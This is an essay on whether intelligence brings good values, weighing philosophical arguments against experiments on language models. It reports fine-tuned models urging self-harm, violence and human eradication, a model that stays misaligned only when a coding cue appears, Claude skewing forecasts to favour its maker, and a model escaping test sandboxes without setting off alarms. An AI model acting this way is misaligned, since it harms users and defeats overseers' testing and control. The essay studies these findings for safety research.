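Totschnig's other argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, including that a goal is valid only because of some value behind it. It would therefore check its goal against the values it recognized, and drop the goal if they didn't support it. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, so he considers four possible sources: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution, and its own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever is correct.

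This argument therefore doesn't depend on moral realism, but it doesn't imply that the machine will be good. Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paperclip machine and the hope of a superhuman machine that stays under our control are unfounded.

But a machine could understand why people want their goals to serve some value without needing its own goals to do so. Justifications have to stop somewhere. Someone who wants to avoid pain may be unable to name a further value this serves, but they don't start seeking pain as a result. A paperclip machine might similarly treat paperclips as the value behind everything else it does. If values come from an agent's own will, it is hard to see what mistake the machine would be making.

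### Legg on ethical machines

Since 2023, Shane Legg has often said that advanced AI should be good at ethical reasoning, which might seem to conflict with the goal-neutral definition of intelligence he wrote with Hutter. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a profoundly ethical AI also has to be very capable. He said that a person facing a hard ethical decision should calm down, list the options, predict the result of each, and compare the results with their values. He wanted AI systems to do the same, which requires an accurate picture of the world, a good understanding of ethics, and reliable reasoning.

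Patel objected that people who worry about AI fear it will care about the wrong effects of its actions, not that it will misjudge those effects. A model that has read Mao's books understands Maoist ethics too, he said, so what makes it follow the ethics we prefer? Legg answered that people have to specify which principles it should follow, and then keep checking its decisions and reasoning. He regarded the choice of principles as a problem for society rather than a technical one, and said he wasn't sure "optimal ethics" existed.

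*System Two Safety* (Legg, 2023), a short talk, made the same division more explicit. Legg said a safe system would need a good model of the world, good reasoning, and a clear specification of the values people want it to follow. He counted the first two as capabilities, along with the ability to understand the specified values. He thought specifying the values wouldn't be too hard if people wanted fairly normal human ones, because the system would already have learned what those were.

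He was more optimistic two years later. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he said that an AI could in principle become more ethical than people, because it might apply its principles more consistently and reason about them at a superhuman level. For example, it could work out that lying is usually wrong but that it should lie to save someone from attackers. But he was describing a system that reasons from ethics and morals "that we want it to adhere to", and added that there is no single human ethics.

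This is all consistent with his definition. Legg thinks a machine needs intelligence to be reliably ethical, whereas the Tall Order implies that enough intelligence makes it ethical. A surgeon needs to know anatomy, but so does a skilled torturer. Moral insight likewise raises a machine's score on Legg and Hutter's measure only where that insight earns reward.

In the 2025 interview, Legg talked about applying a system's intelligence "not just to achieving goals" but also to making ethical decisions. This fits his definition less neatly, because in his original framework making ethical decisions would be another goal that the environment could reward. He was probably speaking loosely, since he still expected people to supply the values.

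He has changed his mind about the definition in another way. He told Patel that the choice of reference machine, which determines how much weight each task gets, was still unresolved, and that it now seemed natural to emphasize the kinds of environments people live in. Genewein and colleagues make a similar suggestion. Under either suggestion, a high score still wouldn't require good goals.

In September 2026, Legg warned that AI capabilities must not get ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report citing the Financial Times. He would have less reason to worry if he expected greater capability to produce good values.

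### Does a broader definition add anything?

Suppose everyone agreed to call a system intelligent only if it had moral insight. The discovery claim would then be true by definition, as long as there were moral truths to discover. But if people built a machine that was superb at science, planning and persuasion, we would have to ask whether it was also intelligent in this broader sense. That question is just as hard as whether a superb planner would discover moral truths.

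*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* makes a similar argument about the word "autonomous". It draws on duty-based theories of ethics to argue that ethics is part of autonomy, so a truly autonomous machine must be ethical. This may be a good ideal for engineers, but refusing to call a machine autonomous wouldn't make it safer.

Whether a superb planner can have terrible goals depends on moral premises rather than on how we define intelligence. If the Tall Order is true and skill at prediction and planning is enough to discover moral truths, every planner beyond some level of skill would learn what was right and do it, so the orthogonality thesis fails even under Bostrom's narrow definition. If that skill is not enough, or if the truths don't motivate, a superb planner can still have terrible goals, and a broader definition only changes whether we call it intelligent.

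People can disagree about whether Bostrom's agent without a moral faculty counts as superintelligent and still agree on what would be evidence that such an agent is unlikely. If Railton is right, for example, training a system to stop caring about others should also make it worse at solving problems unrelated to ethics.

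## What do language models show about capability and values?

Researchers can test something like Railton's suggestion on language models. They fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it starts giving harmful advice, then check whether it has also become worse at mathematics or following instructions.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, so a single model that turned malicious and stayed just as capable would show that this combination of ability and values is possible, at least at that level of ability. If more capable models nearly always behaved better, we would learn only what current training tends to produce, not which combinations are possible.

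Even an existence proof from a language model has a weakness, since it isn't clear that language models have final goals. When researchers talk about a model's values, they usually mean the propensities they observe, or what the model tends to do when it is free to act in several ways.

### Malicious models that can still do mathematics

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers that had security flaws, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). When asked about things unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told people to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity,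 as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

Betley and colleagues found that about 20% of the model's answers to eight questions were misaligned, but they had picked those questions after seeing that they produced interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide. Whichever figure is right, training on insecure code seems to have caused the misalignment. Giordani notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code when the examples presented it as educational.

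It is harder to say whether the misaligned models lost any ability. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that these models scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, which was lower than the original model's score. But a model can do badly on TruthfulQA because it knows less or because it has become less truthful, so this score can't separate ability from values.

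Domingues and colleagues measured capability and values separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, abuse and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not counted as misbehaving for giving more of it. They measured capability with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

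They express each rise in bad behavior as a share of the largest rise possible. For example, if a model misbehaved in 10% of its answers before fine-tuning and 37% afterwards, it rose by 27 points out of a possible 90, which gives a shift of 0.3. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | Shift in bad behavior | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
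| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

After fine-tuning, Gemma-3-12B behaved considerably worse but scored slightly better on the capability tests. Llama-3.3-70B's behavior changed more, and its score fell by less than two points. Ministral's behavior changed the most, but it also lost the most capability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. That explanation is much more plausible for behaviors such as hallucination, where a model that knows less will look worse, than for abuse or contempt for humanity.

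The last column counts against the claim that ability stayed the same. The models rambled or lost track of what they were saying more often after fine-tuning, so it did some damage, even though the capability tests hardly detected it in most models. Domingues and colleagues scored behavior only in the answers that remained coherent.

Schreiber and Goldstein separated skill from values more cleanly by testing models at several points during fine-tuning. In one of their two runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of its 40 training steps. Its answers to unrelated prompts were then still no worse than those of a copy trained on secure code, but they got much worse later. When asked to complete "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described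 hunting the person down with a gun. Early and late versions of the same model could therefore have nearly the same skill at the task but express very different attitudes to people. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

Wang and colleagues found that training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. They also used a tool that separates a model's activity into features, and found one in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behavior. Two hundred examples would hardly be enough to reteach a model what it knows about the world, so the misalignment probably didn't depend on changing that knowledge.

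Training that improves a model's behavior can also leave its ability largely intact. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training that reduced ten faults, such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving general capability. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* warns that the training may have damaged important capabilities nobody measured. The experiments that made models behave worse may have done so too, since three tests can't rule out a loss in, say, long-term planning, which matters more to the orthogonality thesis than arithmetic does.

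### Did the models' values really change?

These experiments would be weaker evidence if the models had only learned a narrow habit. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data, not the model acquiring an evil personality. They used the model's internal activity before any harmful training to measure how close each test prompt was to the training examples. After the training, closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice.

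The form of the examples mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This cut the effect by 52.5% on average. A person's hatred of humanity would presumably not weaken that much because of a change in format.

Other models behave badly only in certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues gave 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers to a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, and its TruthfulQA score was about as good as the original model's. But when they added an instruction that presented the conversation as a coding task, the model gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Anyone testing it without that instruction would have found it capable and well behaved.

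These results suggest that fine-tuning changes how a model responds in many situations, rather than neatly replacing one final goal with another. They are good evidence that ability and propensity can vary independently, but weaker evidence about agents like the paperclip machine, which pursues the same goal in every situation. They also suggest that it is hard to predict what a particular dataset will teach a model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can look harmless to an automated monitor and still make a small model misaligned.

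### Learning values along with facts

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they absorb values and knowledge together. A model learns by predicting the next words in billions of texts, and the people who wrote those texts mostly said things their readers would find acceptable. To predict the texts well, the model has to pick up what the writers approve of as well as what they know. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will continue with something like "morally wrong", because "a type of motor sport" is far too improbable.

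Heylighen also argues that a reasoner without such values would have too many options to evaluate. This is his version of the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without examining everything. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, sequences. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of 10,000^500 = 10^2000 sequences. No computer could score every sequence in either case and choose the best.

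Animals cope with an explosion of options because pain, taste and fear draw their attention to what matters. Heylighen thinks language models cope because the values they have learned make nearly all continuations too implausible to consider. Asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, a model would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if that were technically feasible. He thinks that if developers forced the model to judge every step only by the number of paperclips, it would face the explosion of options again and become too incompetent to threaten anyone.

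Some of the evidence supports him. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few areas such as talking to vulnerable people about suicide, and showed no general malice. So a model can behave fairly decently with little safety training, as we would expect if it had learned decent values from its other training.

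But the misaligned models are a serious problem for the claim about the frame problem. A model that recommends violence to someone who needs money has still found a fluent and relevant answer among an astronomical number of possible ones. It could still narrow down its options after its values got worse. To do that, it needs a sense of what is relevant to the question, which people with bad values, such as swindlers, also have.

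Heylighen could reply that training on a few thousand examples leaves most of a model's values in place, including those it uses to judge what people find useful or interesting. That is fair, and it means nobody has yet built a capable model with no human values. But if a model can lose its concern for people and keep its sense of relevance, then its capability depends on different values from the ones that would make it safe.

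He also underestimates how much bad behavior the texts contain. He writes that they are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft, but crime novels are full of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that harmful training activates something already present in the model. When they rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" while thinking. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that models may also pick up bad tendencies from the many stories and papers about AI systems that misbehave. A model that learns values from human writing learns about many values, and later training affects which ones it acts on.

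### When moral goodness looks like good grammar

Values and knowledge can also get mixed up inside a model. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* by asking models to rate sentences for morality, grammar and the price of objects they mentioned. They wrote 17 sentences about good or terrible acts, such as donating a kidney to a stranger and selling fake cancer medicine, then added increasing numbers of grammatical errors so that grammar varied independently of morality. People rated the two almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05.

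Many models confused grammar with morality. The correlation between grammar ratings and morality was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.39 for the ten times larger Qwen2.5 72B, and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on average, although the sentence is grammatical. Closed models such as GPT-5.4 mostly avoided this confusion.

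Cho and colleagues found that the models also confused moral value with economic value. They put a watch or a clock in the background of each scene and asked the models for its economic value. Human moral ratings correlated with the real prices at 0.05, but the models' moral and economic ratings correlated at 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model. The influence ran mainly from morality to the other judgements. Morality distorted how the models judged grammar and price, but their moral ratings closely matched people's and hardly depended on grammar.

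This shows that models don't store moral and factual judgements separately, which might seem to support Heylighen, but the entanglement made the models worse at judging grammar. When Cho and colleagues reversed the part of the models' internal activity that represented morality, the entanglement no longer impaired their grammar judgements. In this case, at least, interfering with how a model represents morality improved its performance on an unrelated task. The result is little evidence about motivation, though, because a model can represent an act as wrong without having any tendency to avoid it.

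A model's own apparent interests may also influence its factual judgements. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes how Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower figures to users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, the company that makes it, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. We would not expect this difference if values and beliefs were strictly separate.

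In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the boundary between capability and values. Language models contain hundreds of small components called attention heads. The researchers ranked these heads by how well their activity distinguished harmless answers from harmful ones, or honest answers from false ones, then suppressed the top 15%. In Qwen3-8B, the share of harmless responses to one set of malicious requests fell from 56% to 28%, whereas suppressing the same number of random heads did not lower it. The model handled ordinary text from Wikipedia and newspapers as well as before.

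But the heads for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness overlapped a lot, so suppressing one group also affected the other values. Helpfulness is close to an ability, and honesty scores depend partly on knowledge. Ma and colleagues found that a model's values are partly separable from its general command of language, but not that its values are fully separable from its capabilities.

### Do larger models have more settled values?

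Even if developers can change a model's values without changing its abilities, greater ability might still affect its values in some regular way. Mazeika and colleagues claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have coherent values of their own, beyond the biases they repeat from their training data. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to their answers. Such a function fits well only if the answers are consistent with one another. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) summarizes their main finding that the functions fitted larger models' answers better.

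This is the kind of link between intelligence and values that Taylor expected, and it doesn't imply that the values improve.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt the finding itself. They point out in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, much as Hanson complained that we could explain any behavior as the pursuit of some preference. A better test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. Someone who would rather save ten people than receive a car should also prefer saving twenty people to receiving the car.

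They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a version at least as often as any less desirable one, so its seven results should never go down. These are the shares of cases in which three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
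|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model was the most coherent both times, and letting the smallest model reason helped it more than making it larger would have. The test is strict because one slight dip among seven results counts as a failure. The models may also differ in more than size, since companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Still, if values simply became more coherent as models got larger, the largest model should have been the most coherent.

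### Consistent villains or a hot mess?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another:

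Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern. In a hypothetical example, a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A larger model has 0.05 of each, so its error-incoherence is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50. The larger model has a quarter of the error and half the variance, but twice the error-incoherence.

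Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although that last trend was noisy.

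Hägele and colleagues also asked one group of people to rank various AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently.

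If they are right, current methods are unlikely to produce the paperclip machine, because it would need to plan for years without losing track of its goal. But their measure isn't a very good guide to goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but nobody would say it wants to get chemistry wrong. A model with a secret goal might answer every question correctly until it had a reason not to, and its error would be zero until then. Incoherence can also rise just because a model has stopped making its consistent mistakes, as in the example with invented numbers. Models much more capable than the ones they tested now exist, so the trend may have changed.

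The result also doesn't support the view that intelligence brings good values, because an agent that doesn't consistently pursue anything doesn't consistently pursue human welfare.

### Are larger models easier to corrupt?

Some studies suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on insecure code reliably caused misalignment in only two of the twelve open models they tested, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four of its models, including Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues saw the same trend among different-sized versions of GPT-4o that were large enough to answer coherently. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example,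 which would apply to bad examples too.

Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they may have missed a change that happens only in larger models. They also used a wider range of harmful data, which affected several models that would probably have resisted fine-tuning on insecure code. Their two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Better training could explain this, but the fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8's unusual network, which may be why that model hardly changed.

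These findings don't fit the idea that a more intelligent system would keep good values because it understands them better. But they show only a tendency in a few families of models, and it could disappear if developers changed their training methods.

Anthropic's models illustrate how much depends on training. Anthropic decided that it had to improve its safety training after Claude 4 did harmful things in tests where it worked as an agent. The company says that its models since Claude Opus 4.5 have been substantially better aligned. Those later models are generally more capable too, but Anthropic had also changed its safety training, its training data, and the tasks and rewards it used for reinforcement learning, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that behavior improves with intelligence. In one experiment, Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which the model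 advised people about ethical dilemmas, and this alone reduced the rate of harmful behavior in such tests to zero.

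## Did the separation shape how AI capabilities are tested?

AI testers give mostly practical reasons for testing capabilities separately from alignment, so the goal-neutral definition of intelligence may not have led them to do it. Anthropic, for example, could report that its later models were both more capable and better aligned because it had tested the two separately. This resembles Bostrom's graph, with a set of tests for each axis. But employers also give applicants a skills test and ask a former manager whether they are honest, and they don't need a definition of intelligence to see that both questions matter.

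### Dangerous abilities and dangerous tendencies

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed testing AI models for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to find out both whether a model is capable of causing such harm and whether it has the propensity to do so.

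"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities a model might have, including breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons and escaping from the machines it runs on. To test a model's propensities, the paper suggests checking whether the model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or colludes with other AI systems against people.

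Shevlane and colleagues separated the tests because a dangerous capability can lead to harm in two ways. A person could misuse it, or the model could use it harmfully without anyone asking. Controls on who can use a model help against misuse but do little about a model that misbehaves by itself. They therefore recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They didn't define intelligence or mention the orthogonality thesis.

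Their proposal assumes that a capable model might behave badly. Someone who expects intelligence to bring good values would see less need to test the propensities of the most capable models. But Shevlane and colleagues based the assumption on developers' imperfect methods for steering training, not on an argument about possible minds. Even a model with excellent values might help a terrorist who tricked it, so testers would still want to know what it could do.

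The older debate probably had more influence on which propensities Shevlane and colleagues chose. Omohundro had predicted that a chess robot would resist being switched off and try to gain resources, and they drew on later work about the same behaviors. Armstrong co-wrote one of the papers they cite on shutdown.

Reporting alignment and capability results separately can also be useful. If a company learns that a rival's model is more capable, it may rush its own model out and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that companies could tell one another promptly about alignment problems but report dangerous capabilities only when they exceed a high threshold.

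Some properties, such as how a model pursues goals, involve both capability and alignment. Shevlane and colleagues wanted testers to examine both how well a model can pursue a goal and whether it pursues goals more single-mindedly than its developers intended.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes description from evaluation instead. In its example, GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 in coherence and knowledge, but we may judge it worse because it can produce weapon designs that GPT-2 can't. The harm in this example comes from a capability, though, so we can disapprove of what people might do with GPT-5 without saying anything about its own goals.

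Companies still report capability and alignment results separately. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. It then describes Astra as OpenAI's best-aligned model and introduces a new test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's claim about alignment combines how well the model understands what users intend, which is a capability, with whether it restrains its own behavior, which is a propensity. OpenAI says it cares about both because they let users delegate tasks with more confidence.

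The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes checking a model for worrying propensities as one part of oversight, along with monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it tried.

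"Reliably" rules out lucky guesses. The condition about trying rules out other misleading successes. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks it for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it hasn't added the numbers. To check for this, a tester can change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes to 58. The tester can also reword the question as "the sum of 23 and 34", which should leave the answer the same.

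By "trying", Harding and Sharadin mean only that aiming at the task explains the model's output better than aiming at something else does. A good explanation must also predict what the model would do if the question were different. They don't assume that the model has a will. Yudkowsky gave Hanson a similar answer about when to say that a system wants something.

Their account suggests running the model under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts, and discarding the answers where it wasn't trying to do the task. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining answers under at least one set of conditions. For example, WorstFish is a chess bot that loses on purpose, but the engine inside it can still win.

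Testing capabilities brings goals back in, because the model has to aim at the goal of the test. A model that gets a low score may be unable or unwilling to do the task. Or the testers may have done a poor job of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out the model's best performance.

Suppose two models each solve 40 of 100 programming problems by default. Testers then improve the prompt, let the models run their code, and get both to solve 75. Counting the attempts shows how different the models were at first:

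| Model and conditions | Problems attempted | Problems solved | Success when it tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, default | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Model B, default | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Either model, after elicitation | 100 | 75 | 75% |

Model A was already good at the problems it attempted, and elicitation mainly got it to attempt the others, while Model B was already trying but needed better conditions to succeed. The 40% measures what an ordinary user would get from either model. The 75% is a better estimate of capability, but it is a minimum because a better prompt might raise it further. Neither figure measures how often the models would write programs without being asked.

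If the testers had used extra training instead of a better prompt, they might have taught the models something new. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a different model. They add that if very little training is enough to produce a skill, the original model probably had it already.

The distinction matters a lot in a test UK AISI ran on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. UK AISI asked the model to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out of the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

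The 45% is an estimate of capability, and the 64% is evidence of propensity. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 0.36 × 0.45 = 16% of runs there. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was hardly better at escaping than its predecessors. But 45% may overstate the capability if the model tended to refuse when escape looked difficult. Harding and Sharadin urge caution about claiming a capability when a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks.

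Their account also explains what safety training usually does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. A model trained this way writes hate speech much less often, but clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can easily get it to do so again. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes what the model tries to do rather than what it can do.

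They admit that perfect safety training would be a problem for their account. If no prompt could ever get a model to try to write hate speech, we would want to say that it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They consider counting only what a model is at all likely to do, but this would make capability depend partly on propensity, at least in extreme cases.

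### How much of its ability does a model use?

A model can also try without trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities to achieve the goal it has been given. They calculate it like this:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

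Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model being tested would reach 17 cm if it used its abilities fully. If it actually reaches 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsy model that did its best could score 1, and a model that skillfully built the shortest tower would get a negative score.

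The difficult part is finding out what the model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. In the tower task, the model had to measure blocks with an inaccurate ruler and knew that repeated measurements would help. They first asked it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated 10,000 attempts, using its errors from those estimates, to work out how tall a tower it should have been able to build.

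They also asked models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires comparing many arrangements. In another version, the models had to build the towers one move at a time, while 20% of their moves went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all of this with the inaccurate ruler.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, even when tasks involved no more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated a note that it should probably measure each block more than once, but it took only a single measurement and built worse towers as a result.

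Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property. Goal-directedness was also different from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

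Legg and Hutter's measure can't separate skill from effort, because a very able agent that made little effort could score the same as a weaker one that did its best. This is one reason to doubt that testers got their distinction between capability and propensity from the goal-neutral definition. But the debate about AI danger did help motivate this test. Everitt, who had co-written a review of AI safety with Hutter, cites Bostrom and Omohundro to explain why goal-directedness matters, since a machine that isn't very goal-directed is less likely to take extreme measures.

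A model that seems not to be trying might instead be bad at combining two things it can do separately, such as measuring blocks and arranging them. But Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general plan. The models may also have been pursuing other goals, since developers often train them to keep answers short and finish quickly. The tested models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how hard current models try.

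A follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), starts from the same difficulty, that an agent may fail because it lacks ability rather than a goal. The researchers tested the agent's behavior and searched its internal activity for information about the goal. The agent coped well when they changed the task without making it harder, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it.

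### Finding the goal of a game

Chollet's definition of intelligence clearly shaped the ARC puzzles, which he designed around efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, released an interactive version in March 2026. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test therefore compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

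The puzzles are simple turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to experiment to discover how each game works and what counts as finishing a level (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026). The launch paper lists "goal-setting" as one of the four abilities tested and defines it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. An earlier report from the foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists "alignment" among the capabilities the games require.

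The scoring suggests that this is not a norm-including definition, although it sounds like one. The designers chose a completion condition for each level, and a player has to work it out. Someone who ignored it and arranged the colored squares into a pretty pattern would have set a goal and might find the result desirable, but would score nothing. A paperclip machine could do very well if it expected a high score to lead to more paperclips. Like Legg and Hutter's agent, a player has to learn what the environment rewards, but its own final goal can stay the same.

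When the test came out, people could solve all the games and leading models scored below 1%. Scores have risen quickly since then, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers:

| Model | Month (2026) | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
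| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | not applicable |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.2. The winner of the foundation's separate competition, which required open-source systems that run offline, scored 72.56%.

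Constantin's title implies that a harness is not part of the model and so shouldn't earn the model credit. OpenAI had taken a different view in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness had not let the model retain its reasoning or condense its earlier work when it ran out of space. With both settings on, the model's score tripled, and it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

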